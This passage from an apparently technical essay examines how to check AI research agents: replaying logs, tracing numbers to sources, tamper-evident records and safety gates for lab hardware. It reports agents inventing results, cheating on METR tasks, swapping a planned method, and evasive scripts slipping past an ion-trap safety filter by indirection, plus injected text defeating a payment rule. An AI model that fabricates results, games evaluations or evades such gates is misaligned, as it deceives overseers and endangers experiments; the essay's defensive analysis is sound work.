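| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | None reported |

A gate that required a time horizon below 24 hours would have passed the model under one rule and blocked it under the other two. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR's standard rule, which predates this test, counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours. Having a fixed rule kept METR from choosing the answer it preferred but did not make the answer accurate, and METR considers none of the three figures robust.

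Even a rule fixed in advance can exclude runs that should count. AutoResearch's audit excludes a fresh run if its training loss is more than twice that of the original run, in case the hardware was at fault. But an unstable configuration could also produce such a loss, and excluding the run would make that configuration look more reliable than it is. In the filtering experiment, the plan could allow the controller to exclude a run only for a hardware fault that the machine logged, and require a repeat with the same seed. A run that fails for any other reason would stay in the results with a score the plan specifies in advance, such as the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

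## Checking a run that cannot be repeated

Fresh seeds can settle whether the filter helps because the team is able to train the small model again. It may not be able to collect the document ratings again, since they came from a hosted model. What a gate can demand depends on the kind of repeat that is possible:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Evidence a gate can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable | The same inputs always give the same output | Computing the percentage from the saved answers | A second run in a clean environment, with identical output |
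| Repeatable only in distribution | A new run gives another output from the same range of possibilities | Training the small model on a new seed | Several fresh runs and a decision rule fixed in advance |
| Not repeatable | Nobody can draw another output from the same process | Rating documents with a model that the vendor has since withdrawn | The original outputs, a trustworthy record of how they arose, and consistency checks on both |

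Laboratory steps that use up their samples are also not repeatable, and a training run that nobody can afford twice might as well be.

A step that was repeatable when it ran can become unrepeatable later. While the rating model is online, the team can rerun it and draw ratings from the same distribution. Once the vendor withdraws the model, the team has only what it saved. The vendor decides when that happens, so the gate for the dataset should treat every call to a hosted model as unrepeatable from the start.

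### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each choice. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often still produces different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why in detail.

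Rounding can keep a run from repeating exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, a program that computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in the first rounding, but it gets 0.1 from 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums.

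In text generation, the order in which numbers are added changes with the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each row among several cores and add their partial sums afterwards. A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this is wrong for text generation, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives identical results every time.

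The result for one user therefore depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that choice. In the filtering experiment, a document on the border between a 3 and a 4 could enter or leave the dataset because of other users' traffic.

The lab's remedy, published in September 2025, is a set of *batch-invariant kernels*, small programs that run on the graphics processor and always add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They cover the three operations in a language model that involve long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. According to a forum user's summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions with the normal version of the serving program vLLM,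 and only one with the new kernels. The new kernels were slower, and a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42, or about 62% longer. The lab also released its code, which, as Willison (2025) noted, runs the open model Qwen3-8B deterministically.

Other developers adopted this within days. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a deterministic mode for SGLang, another program for serving models, with an average slowdown of 34% on its two faster set-ups. In 50 trials of a test that mixed prompts of different lengths, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. This mode also accepts a seed for each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same text even above temperature zero. With further settings for the training software, two separate reinforcement-learning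 runs produced identical curves.

At that time, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Models spread over more than two processors needed further changes. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging. The guarantee also covers only one combination of hardware and software, because a different processor or library version may round differently. A team that wants to repeat a run exactly has to archive the environment along with the code.

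If the team sets all this up for the small model, training it again with the same seed should give the same 71.0%. A match is good evidence that the number is real and that the saved code produced it. But if the original score came from a lucky seed, an exact repeat would reproduce it, so the claim still needs the fresh seeds.

### What a hosted model still rules out

Deterministic kernels help only whoever runs the server. A customer who calls a hosted model doesn't choose the kernels and can't save the weights.

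A hosted model can also become unavailable suddenly. In *Pollard*, Syed and Silaghi (2026) tested a system that records and replays agents' steps. Two of their trials failed because Gemini 2.5 Pro was unavailable, although the provider had just accepted a token-counting request. They advise teams to assume that a hosted model's name will work only for a time.

A rerun can be misleading if the vendor has updated the rating model under the same name. Suppose the team rates 1,000 documents again and 80 get a different rating. The old ratings may have been unstable all along, or the new model may apply a different standard, and the team can't distinguish these explanations from the rerun alone. The team also can't find out later how the old model would have responded to a better prompt.

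Most of this evidence is easy to collect while the model is still available. The team could have the model rate 500 documents twice during the original job, which would show how much its ratings vary when nothing else changes. A stronger safeguard would be to use an open-weight model for the ratings and archive it with the dataset. The gate for the plan is the right place to choose the model, because switching later would change the experiment.

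### Replaying a run from its log

Even if nobody can run the agent's model again, a program can reconstruct what the agent did from a complete log. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes an open-source system called ActiveGraph that works this way. Its log is a list of events that the system can only add to. Each event records what happened, when, which component caused it and which earlier event set it off. For a model call, replay works as follows:

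1. The system computes a hash of the whole request: the instructions, the messages, the name of the model, the available tools and the required output format.
2. It sends the request to the model and stores the response in the log under that hash.
3. To replay the run, it starts from an empty state and applies the events in order.
4. When the agent's code makes a request again, the system looks up the hash and returns the stored response, without calling the model.

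ActiveGraph has two modes for handling requests that don't match a recorded one. In *permissive* mode, it sends them to the model and records the responses as new events. In *strict* mode, it runs the agent's code again and compares each new event with the recorded one, stopping at the first difference. For example, code that reads the current time may run in permissive mode but fail in strict mode because the time has changed.

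A gate should use strict replay. If somebody has edited the rating prompt since the original run, strict replay stops at the first document. Permissive replay would collect new ratings without warning from whatever model the vendor now offers, and the team would check a dataset it never trained on.

Nakajima's worked example researches three invented companies. It contains 671 events and 103 model calls, and two runs of it produce identical logs. Both runs take their model responses from recordings, so the matching logs demonstrate only replay. Nakajima states that replay doesn't make the agent itself reproducible.

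Looking up a stored response by its request alone can also return the wrong response. An agent might read the score file, repair the scoring script and read the file again. The two read requests are identical, but the correct responses differ. Pollard avoids this by including the preceding step and the attempt number in the hash. In Syed and Silaghi's tests, a cache that ignored this history made 930 wrong matches, while Pollard made none. Pollard's strict replay also never called an outside service in 155 tests.

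### Why 31 of 111 coding runs did not reproduce

Replay from stored responses doesn't show whether the tools would give the same results again. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this on recorded runs of two coding agents that had tried to fix real software issues. They executed every recorded command again in a fresh copy of the original environment, with the model making no new choices. After each command, a program compared the printed output, the return code and the changed files with the record, ignoring expected differences such as timestamps, durations and temporary file paths.

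For the smaller agent, 80 of 111 runs (72%) reproduced from start to finish, as did 70 of 94 (74%) for the larger one. In 30 of the smaller agent's 31 failures, the first mismatch was in the printed output, and in the other it was in the changed files. Some commands printed random tokens or freshly generated names, and others listed items in an arbitrary order. The command `git stash`, which sets unfinished code changes aside, accounted for 11 of the failures. Shen and colleagues dropped all 31 runs because anything they did from a different state would have belonged to a different run.

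They count the 80 as exact, which is a little generous. Only 45 matched as printed, apart from the ignored values. Another 31 matched after the program sorted the lines, and four matched only when it compared which characters occurred and ignored their order. A gate that checks numbers needs a stricter comparison, because that last test treats 71.0 and 70.1 as the same result.

The conditions were also favorable, because the environment was a frozen image and no command could reach the network. Research agents download data and call hosted models, so I expect fewer of their runs to reproduce without stored responses. Many of the mismatches look harmless, though. If a replayed filter writes the same dataset but prints a different temporary name, the gate can accept it as long as no later step depended on the name. Comparing the artifacts that later steps use before comparing the printed text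 would avoid many false blocks.

### What replay proves

If the log is complete and unaltered, replay shows what happened and that the later computation follows from the recorded responses. For the filtered dataset, the team can confirm that the hosted model gave a certain document a 4 and that the selection code kept the document because of that score. If somebody had typed a better score into the score file, the team would detect the change because the replayed code would produce the original score.

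But replay can't detect whether the document deserved a 4, because it reproduces poor choices along with good ones. Trehan and Chopra's agent swapped the planned method for a simpler one, and a perfect replay would have reproduced the swap. Syed and Silaghi make the same point about outside services, whose answers may have been wrong when the system recorded them.

To learn whether the model would make the same choice again, the team has to rerun the decision. They can do this if the model is still available and they saved the state from just before the decision.

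### Branching from a saved state

Shen and colleagues did this on a large scale. They restored an agent to a given step of a failed run and let it continue from the original history with a new random seed. They ran 8 to 32 continuations and used the share that succeeded to estimate the agent's chance of success from that step. In one run, nine of 32 continuations from step 5 solved the task. At step 6 the agent turned to the wrong part of the code, and none of the 32 continuations from there solved it. The command at step 6 was a harmless file search, so a check of that command alone would have found nothing wrong.

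Language-model judges were bad at finding such steps. Shen and colleagues gave four of them the transcripts and asked them to identify the first mistake. The agent's chance of success had not fallen at 66% of the steps they named. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Branching is therefore a better guide than a judge's reading of the log for deciding how far back a gate should send rejected work.

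This method took an average of 331 continuations per run, about 55 of them only to test the judges, and even the full procedure would identify the most damaging step exactly in just 28% of simulated cases. Coding tasks also come with tests that decide whether a continuation succeeded. The filtering experiment has no such tests, but the team could rerun the agent several times from a single decision and count its choices. If the agent picked a cut-off of 4 in the original run and picks it again in nine of ten reruns, the choice is at least stable. If the reruns scatter between 2 and 5, the write-up should present the cut-off as arbitrary, or the plan should set it in advance.

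A log lets a team branch a run without repeating the earlier steps. ActiveGraph can start a branch at step 150 of a 200-step run, take the first 149 steps from the record, and execute only the rest. The record restores the agent's own state, but not a web page that has changed since.

### Tracing each number to its source

Some of the best checks don't require running the agent. The team can recompute the percentage from the saved answers and select the documents again from the stored ratings, as the contract for the dataset requires. These checks work only if the agent keeps its raw data. If it saves an average and deletes the individual scores, nobody can tell later whether it left any out of the average.

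Where a report contains many numbers, each one needs a path back to the data. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes how the developers of DREAMS, an agent system that runs materials simulations, built such paths after early versions had invented results. They list five recurring failures, which could look like this in the filtering experiment:

| Failure in DREAMS | Equivalent in the filtering experiment |
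|---|---|
| Final result invented outright | The agent reports 71.0% without having scored the model |
| Intermediate input invented | It makes up a learning rate and says an earlier test selected it |
| Number worked out without a tool | It averages five scores in its own text and gets the average wrong |
| Tool's verdict overridden | The search finds benchmark questions, but the agent reports a clean dataset |
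| Stale result reused | It reports a score from before the team removed the 212 unrated documents |

In DREAMS, only a tool call can create a result. The system stores each result with a unique ID, the tool's name and settings, the agent's reasons for those settings, and references to the earlier results used. One of these IDs must accompany every number in a report and any setting that a person has marked as sensitive, meaning that it can change the answer. A program then checks that the cited result exists and that the values match.

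Other safeguards cover what this check misses. Arithmetic and numbers taken from raw files go through tools that require the relevant text as evidence. A supervising agent decides in advance which results the report must contain, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient one.

A score can match the record and still be stale, so the check has to follow the links back and confirm that the score came from the current dataset. An agent could also justify a setting by citing a real but unrelated result. DREAMS has a judge check for this. The judge rejects, for example, a setting for one simulation parameter that cites a test of another. In one run, the judge used about 10% of all the tokens.

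The developers tested five models as judges on 145 cases, 62 legitimate and 83 with a planted fault. Claude Fable 5 approved three of the faulty cases and flagged one legitimate case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved only one faulty case but flagged ten of the legitimate cases (16%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved seven faulty cases and flagged eight legitimate ones.

These are good results, but the developers tuned the judge's instructions on the same cases and wrote the fakes themselves, so a new kind of fabrication may fool the judge more often. The tracing system is still in development and was not part of the published DREAMS paper. Its strongest part is the plain program that compares values, and a small team could build a version of that in a few days.

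### Logs that show tampering

All these checks rely on the log being accurate. A simple way to protect it is to store in each entry a hash of the entry before it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for agents that manage cloud servers. If someone changes a recorded score from 69.6% to 71.0%, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all its hashes, so the latest hash has to be stored outside the log, under someone else's control. Pollard writes it to a separate database and refuses to put it in the log file. Syed and Silaghi tested their checks with the hash held outside the log by altering stored runs. The checks detected all 1,470 meaningful changes and flagged none of the 120 permitted edits. Syed and Silaghi chose the kinds of change themselves, so other kinds could still go undetected.

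An outside service can also certify that a file existed at a given time. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs that attaches a signature and this kind of timestamp to its records. A team could use the timestamp to show that it wrote its acceptance rule before anyone saw the score, which is otherwise hard to prove.

A sealed log can still be wrong or incomplete. The seal shows only that nobody has altered the entries since they were sealed, and it preserves false entries along with true ones. NovaFabric's recorder also lets the agent continue by default when recording fails, which leaves gaps in the log, on the principle that monitoring should never interrupt the work. That may suit a customer-service agent, but when the agent is collecting ratings that nobody can collect again, the controller should stop the job if recording fails, because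 the evidence from unrecorded calls can't be recovered.

### Repeating a random sample of steps

The team may be able to repeat some steps even if it can't afford to repeat them all. Suppose a share *f* of the steps is faulty, and the controller picks *n* of them at random to run again. If a repeat always exposes a fault, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of faulty steps | 10 repeated | 50 repeated | 100 repeated | 300 repeated |
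|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, repeating about 3/f steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one faulty step, where f is the fraction of steps that are faulty. This assumes a run with many steps. In a short run, the chance is slightly higher because the controller doesn't pick the same step twice. If three of 60 tool calls are faulty, repeating ten of them has a 43% chance of catching at least one.

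Random sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If the filtered dataset held a million documents, the 212 unrated ones would make up about 0.02% of it, and a random sample would need around 14,000 documents for a 95% chance of including one. Comparing the dataset with the stored ratings finds all 212 in seconds, so sampling makes sense only where no program can check everything, such as when judging the quality of the ratings.

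Repeating a step may also miss its fault. If repeats expose only half of the faulty steps, then 300 repeats at a 1% fault rate have a 78% chance of catching at least one fault, instead of 95%. Ratings are especially hard to check this way because the model may give a different rating the second time even if the first was sound. The team has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a fault. If the model is no longer available, a person can read the sampled documents and rate them by hand.

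Finding no faults in a sample limits how high the fault rate is likely to be, but doesn't show that it is zero. Shen and colleagues evaluated a random 10% of their agents' distinct solutions a second time to see whether the test software was reliable. They planned to evaluate everything twice if more than 3% of the results disagreed. None of the 46 repeated evaluations disagreed with the first. That is reassuring, but with a true disagreement rate of up to 6.3%, a sample of 46 would still show no disagreements at least 5% of the time. They would have needed 99 repeats without a disagreement to rule out a rate above 3% with the same confidence.

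As with hidden test cases, the agent shouldn't know the sample in advance, so the controller should draw it after the work is done.

### Validating the process in advance

Manufacturers have a long-standing rule for products they can't fully inspect. For example, the surest way to test the heat seal on a sterile medical instrument's pouch is to pull it open, which ruins the product. When later measurement can't verify the output, clause 8.5.1 f of ISO 9001:2015, the general standard for quality management, requires the company to validate the process itself by showing that it can achieve the planned result, and to repeat the validation periodically.

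Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the corresponding standard for medical devices, also covers output that the company could verify but doesn't. The company needs acceptance criteria, qualified equipment and staff, records, rules for approving changes, and criteria for when to validate again. If it uses statistics, it has to justify its sample sizes. For the pouch, engineers would find the range of temperature, pressure and time that gives a strong seal, and confirm that range by tearing open a sample of pouches. They would monitor those settings during production and validate again after a change to the machine or the material.

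The rule applies to AI agents only by analogy, since neither clause mentions them, but the analogy works well for the document ratings. Like the sealing machine, the hosted model repeats one narrow task, in this case a million times with the same prompt. Before the job starts, people could rate 300 documents by hand, and the team could require the model to agree with them on, say, 95% of the decisions to keep or drop. The team would need to repeat this check for any new model version, prompt or kind of document.

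Monitoring matters more here than in the factory because the vendor may change the model without telling anyone. The team could mix 50 documents from the validation set into each day's requests. If an update changed the ratings of 5% of all documents, at least one of the 50 ratings would change on 92% of days. Some ratings vary anyway, so the team first has to measure how many changes are normal. When a day has more changes than normal, the team sets aside every rating since the last good day.

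The rule fits much less well when the agent designs the experiment. Sealing one pouch is very similar to sealing the next, but an agent that has handled 50 data filters correctly may still fail on a physics problem. Engineers also know which settings make a strong seal, but nobody knows what to control to get a sound conclusion. Things that are easy to monitor, such as the number of tool calls, are weak evidence of whether a conclusion is sound.

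The model may also be replaced before a team can finish testing it. To show with 95% confidence that an agent reaches a wrong conclusion in fewer than 1% of cases, the team would need to run 299 test experiments without an error. At ScientistTwo's average cost, these would total about $1.1 million, and someone would have to know the right answer to every one. The team would have to repeat the whole series for a new model. Narrowing the claim to one family of tasks, such as data filters for small models, makes the tests more relevant but doesn't reduce the number needed.

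For runs that cannot be repeated, the controller suits process validation better than the agent does, because its logging, hashing and deterministic checks can stay the same while models and tasks change. The team can also test these functions with little effort by planting faults. This validation would cover how the system records and checks experiments, but a person would still have to judge whether each experiment's design is sound.

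## Checks before an action that cannot be undone

If an action cannot be undone, the gate has to come before it and inspect the proposed action, such as a script or a list of instrument commands. The gates in the filtering experiment mostly inspect something that a step has already produced, which works because a faulty dataset does no harm until somebody trains on it. But rejecting the result achieves nothing after a robot has pipetted the last of a sample into the wrong well or a supplier has shipped an unwanted order.

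A proposed action is harder to check than a result because the gate has to predict what the action will do. The gate can compare the commands with rules, run them in a simulator or send them to a person for review, but all three methods depend on somebody knowing in advance what could go wrong.

Even the filtering experiment includes a few actions that cannot be undone. The agent could delete the unfiltered documents to save space, publish a dataset that contains private text, or spend the whole rating budget on a faulty prompt.

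### Runtime assurance

Control engineers use *runtime assurance* when they need a component that they cannot fully verify. They surround it with a few simple parts that they can verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor tracks its state. Engineers work out beforehand the set of states from which a much simpler controller could still keep the machine within its limits. When the machine gets close to the edge of that set, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

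Safety then depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, however badly the complex controller behaves. ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017, describes this approach for aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It looks well suited to agents, which are even harder to certify.

Suppose an agent controls a heating block that must never exceed 100 °C. The monitor reads the temperature once a second, the heater can add at most 2 °C in that time, and the block may warm by another 3 °C after the power goes off. The monitor therefore has to cut the power at

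100 − 2 − 3 = 95 °C,

or at 94 °C if the thermometer can read one degree too low. This limit works for any heating program the agent might write.

The method needs a state that the monitor can observe, a region that engineers know to be safe, and a fallback that takes effect in time. The heating block meets all three conditions, but much laboratory work does not.

A thermometer gives a reading every second, but the composition of a reaction mixture may be unknown until somebody measures a sample hours later. A monitor can also confirm that a pipette moved 50 microliters without detecting that the bottle contained the wrong reagent.

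Manufacturers publish the highest safe speed of a centrifuge, but no list of safe mixtures can be complete. An agent that looks for new reactions will often propose mixtures that nobody has tried.

Some actions may also have no fallback. A controller can bring a centrifuge to a stop, but it can't separate two liquids that have already reacted or recall a message that somebody has read. Runtime assurance therefore works well for protecting equipment but much less well for protecting the experiment.

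When no later fallback exists, the gate can block the action if doing nothing is safe. A reaction that needs cooling after 30 minutes could overheat while the gate waits for a person to approve the cooling. The gate should therefore require approval of the whole sequence, including the cooling, before the reaction starts.

### A gate for trapped-ion experiments

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind at Duke University. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8, controls lasers and electronics around two ions in an electric trap. It writes its own control programs instead of choosing from a library of routines. Every call from the agent goes to a program called the safety-filter, which forwards it to the hardware only with a token for that exact call.

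The filter reviews a script as follows:

1. It scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands that start other programs on the host computer.
2. It runs the script in a simulator, where software models replace the instruments, and records every operation that the script would perform.
3. It compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits that the operator has set for that device. A single value outside its limits blocks the script.
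4. If everything is within the limits, it issues a token that works once.

If the simulator cannot reach a verdict, the script goes to a person. No language model takes part in the decision. The operator's configuration determines how much the agent may do alone:

| Action | Who or what authorizes it |
|---|---|
| Laser scans and pulses within the limits | The filter |
| A setting outside the limits | Nobody; the filter blocks the script |
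| Turning off the field that holds the ions | A person |
| Changing the signal from an external waveform generator, which the simulator does not cover | A person, who can approve a set number of uses at once |
| Opening the valve that lets oxygen into the chamber | Nobody; the configuration denies it |
| Switching on the oven that supplies atoms | Nobody; the agent has no connection to it |

Turning off the field requires a person because all the ions would escape and the team would have to reload the trap. A fallback that cuts the power would therefore be a bad choice here.

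Wang and colleagues attacked the filter with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal parts. They used the live control hardware of a second trap, at the University of Maryland, with no ions in it. The filter rejected every script that openly exceeded a configured limit, even when the value built up gradually over a loop. It also approved all 631 scripts that represented ordinary calibration work. The true rate of false blocks would probably be below 0.5% if those scripts were a random sample of ordinary work, but they came from a test set rather than months of normal use.

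Some unsafe scripts got through. A script can choose its next operation based on a measurement, but the simulated photon detector always returns zero, so the simulator tests only the operations that follow a zero reading. Checking every path quickly becomes impossible, because 20 yes-or-no measurements allow more than a million paths. The filter is meant to reject scripts that branch this way, but it can miss the dependence when the code uses intermediate variables. This gap did not affect the calibrations at Duke, because all their operations are fixed in advance.

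Other gaps remain unless the operator closes them. For example, if the operator has not set a limit on total laser power, several channels can each stay within their own limits while their combined power is too high. Script approvals also do not expire, so if the operator tightens a limit and forgets to cancel the old approvals, a previously approved script can still run under the old limit.

Wang and colleagues say the filter blocks devices that the operator never listed and calls a person, but their test results include unlisted channels among the cases that pass. Anyone who copies the design should first test how the filter handles unlisted devices. A separate file-scanning tool can also run the agent's code before the review, which gives the agent a way around the gate. The team has left this route open for convenience and plans to close it later.

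The team also wants to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. In the tests, every evasive script that passed used indirection, such as calling a device under another name, and none of the calibration scripts did. A list of permitted constructs would have separated the two groups, but it may also block legitimate code that is unfamiliar.

The filter does not judge whether an experiment is sensible. When the agent tried to cancel magnetic noise from the power line, it kept adjusting two settings after they had stopped helping, and it repeatedly declared the work finished. Neither behavior endangered the equipment. With advice from the operators, the agent eventually increased how long the ion's signal lasted from about 0.18 to 1.5 milliseconds.

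### Hardware rules and self-checks

A gate with reliable limits can protect an instrument and still let the sample go to waste. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some numbers on this for a system that plans biology experiments and writes the instrument code. A *state machine*, a program with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, controls the order of work. The model drafts a procedure, a judge reviews the science, and the model turns the draft into code. A deterministic rule engine then checks every operation against the limits of 22 instruments. If any operation breaks a rule, the code cannot run and the state machine sends it back for repair.

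Liu and colleagues tested the system in simulation and compared it with several others. These results all come from the same model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| System | Operations within hardware rules | Correct parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no agent | 99.6% | 28.7% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Reflexion | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

The paper emphasizes that compliance rose from 21.0% with ReAct to 95.6% with BioProAgent. But the single prompt, which had no gate, scored even higher on compliance and still got most of its parameters wrong. This is possible because a centrifuge speed, for example, can be safe for the centrifuge but wrong for the cells inside it. BioProAgent's real advantage is in parameter accuracy (last column), though 39% of its parameters were still wrong.

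The same rule engine controls the code and calculates the compliance score, so the score cannot show that a rule is missing. Liu and colleagues state that their safety guarantee requires a complete list of physical constraints and the correct match between each instruction and its device. A simulation built on the same list cannot test whether the list is complete.

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, relies more on a model to check a model's work. It turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robotic workstation called Big Kahuna. According to the trade magazine R&D World, the developers ran each of 20 configurations ten times on five experiments, which ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis across several plates.

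Before the instructions reach the robot, the model checks its own protocol for errors, several times if necessary. Self-checks with a checklist improved the procedure. Without a checklist, they were better at catching wrong amounts of chemicals but sometimes added redundant steps, such as adding water again. Because these self-checks rewrite the protocol, the final version needs a separate check for steps that nobody asked for.

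The workstation loaded files produced by the final version of AutoLabs without error in four of the five experiments, and with occasional problems in the fifth. A file can load without error even if the chemistry is wrong. The physical robot carried out only two of the experiments in full.

Human review also had mixed results. An expert who worked with AutoLabs improved the results significantly but failed to notice that a stirring step had no speed, that caps were on the wrong plate, and that an unintended delay had disabled a timed experiment. AutoLabs produced less accurate results when non-experts answered its questions than when it made the choices itself. Requiring only that "a person approves" is therefore too vague for a gate, and the objective has to specify who reviews the protocol and what they must look for. A program can check for simple omissions such as the stirring speed.

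### Permission by reversibility

A person who has to approve every action soon stops reading the requests. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes reserving human attention for irreversible actions. A program between the agent and its tools buffers reversible changes and can then commit or discard them. Irreversible calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, need a person's approval. The program logs the request, the decision and the outcome under one identifier, so that a reviewer can later match every effect to its approval.

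The same action can be reversible or irreversible depending on how the program carries it out. A file edit is reversible if the program holds the change until it passes its checks and can restore the old version, but not if the edit goes straight to a server the program doesn't control. Deleting the unfiltered documents would be reversible for a month if the controller moved them to its own storage and erased them after that. Making an action reversible, when possible, is usually better than asking a person. A controller can't hold a chemical reaction for checking, but it can hold all the commands for a plate until the whole plan has passed.

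Metere also wants to replace some of the approvals by verifying *skills* in advance. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. If nobody has verified a skill, every irreversible call it leads to needs approval. Once a trusted reviewer has examined it, the actions it declares in advance can go ahead automatically, but all other irreversible actions may still need a person's approval. The agent cannot edit a skill or raise its verification level during a session.

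This suits routine work better than research. An agent that writes a new procedure for each experiment has few verified skills, so most of its irreversible actions would still need a person. The trapped-ion filter avoids this problem by checking each new script, but only because the hardware has a good simulator. Metere bases the proposal on his own software and has so far only outlined a plan for testing it.

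A program can enforce a rule that requires approval before an irreversible action only if approvals appear in the record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five such rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and similar tasks. The records contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

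In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call, so to stop it, a gate would have to hold each call until the check finished. The attacks were recordings, so they don't show how the agents would have reacted to a block.

Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that accepts a payment only if the recipient appeared in earlier data. An attacker who planted one line of text could defeat the rule on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the recipient to the lookup that supplied it closed this gap. An approval similarly needs to be tied to a specific object, or permission to delete one file could be used to delete another.

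Some facilities ask for approval at several points. Hellert (2026) describes a system at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, where the model writes text in a sandbox and never connects to the controls directly. People can confirm the plan, the code and each change to the hardware. The plan review is the best time to question the experiment's purpose, and people who confirm each change can see the exact value before it takes effect.

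### Two incompatible ingredients

Neither a simulator nor a person will stop an action for a reason nobody has thought of. In October 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one asked an AI system to find a useful new reaction. The system combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a Molecule.one platform that includes a robotic laboratory. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that it proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks, with every step in the same container.

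Maria planned 384 reactions in 30 minutes, and human chemists adjusted the plan before the robots started. Some promising intermediate products formed, but the nitrogen did not come off as planned. The chemists then analyzed the products and found that nearly all the reactions contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither they nor the AI system had foreseen.

A program could easily have enforced a rule against combining the two ingredients, but nobody had written that rule. Asking the AI system to search the literature for incompatible pairs might have helped, but it misinterpreted some of the papers it cited, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*.

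A gate can reduce the damage from unknown faults by limiting how much the first attempt uses up. For example, a program without any chemistry knowledge could count how many reactions on a plate contain each pair of ingredients. If most of them share one pair, the gate could require a small trial of that pair first.

In the second round, after the team replaced the problematic ingredient and changed other conditions, 37 of 96 reactions worked. If the original plan had been equally good, eight trial reactions would all have failed only about 2% of the time, so eight failures would have been a good reason to stop. But the team did not know what success rate to expect, and at a rate of 5%, a sound plan would fail all eight trials 66% of the time. Mixing the two shared ingredients alone and measuring the result would be a more direct test.

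The mistake did little harm. One of the 384 reactions avoided the incompatible pair and worked, which helped the chemists plan the next round. In the last round, six of seven reactions succeeded, and by November 1 the team had shown that the method worked with many starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes a laboratory that works at microliter scale, so each failed reaction used very little material. A broad first attempt may be sensible at that scale, but it would be reckless with a patient's only tissue sample.

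### Mistaking a known material for a new one

A gate can also check for a sensible condition using a measurement that cannot show whether the condition is met. The A-Lab at Berkeley used robots to make materials that computer models had predicted. Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. The lab's paper later needed a correction.

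The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, and software compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. The lab used its results to decide what to try next, so a false identification could end the work on a target it had not made.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One of their main objections was that many of the products were probably known materials in which the metals share positions at random, whereas the predicted compounds had each metal in its own set of positions. The two arrangements can produce patterns that differ only in a few faint peaks, and the automated analysis could not reliably tell them apart.

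Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, accepted that a person could analyze the patterns more carefully, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. So the dispute was more about what the products were and whether they were new than about whether the robots had worked. IT之家 now gives the result as 36 of 57 materials, but doesn't explain why this differs from the 2023 figures.

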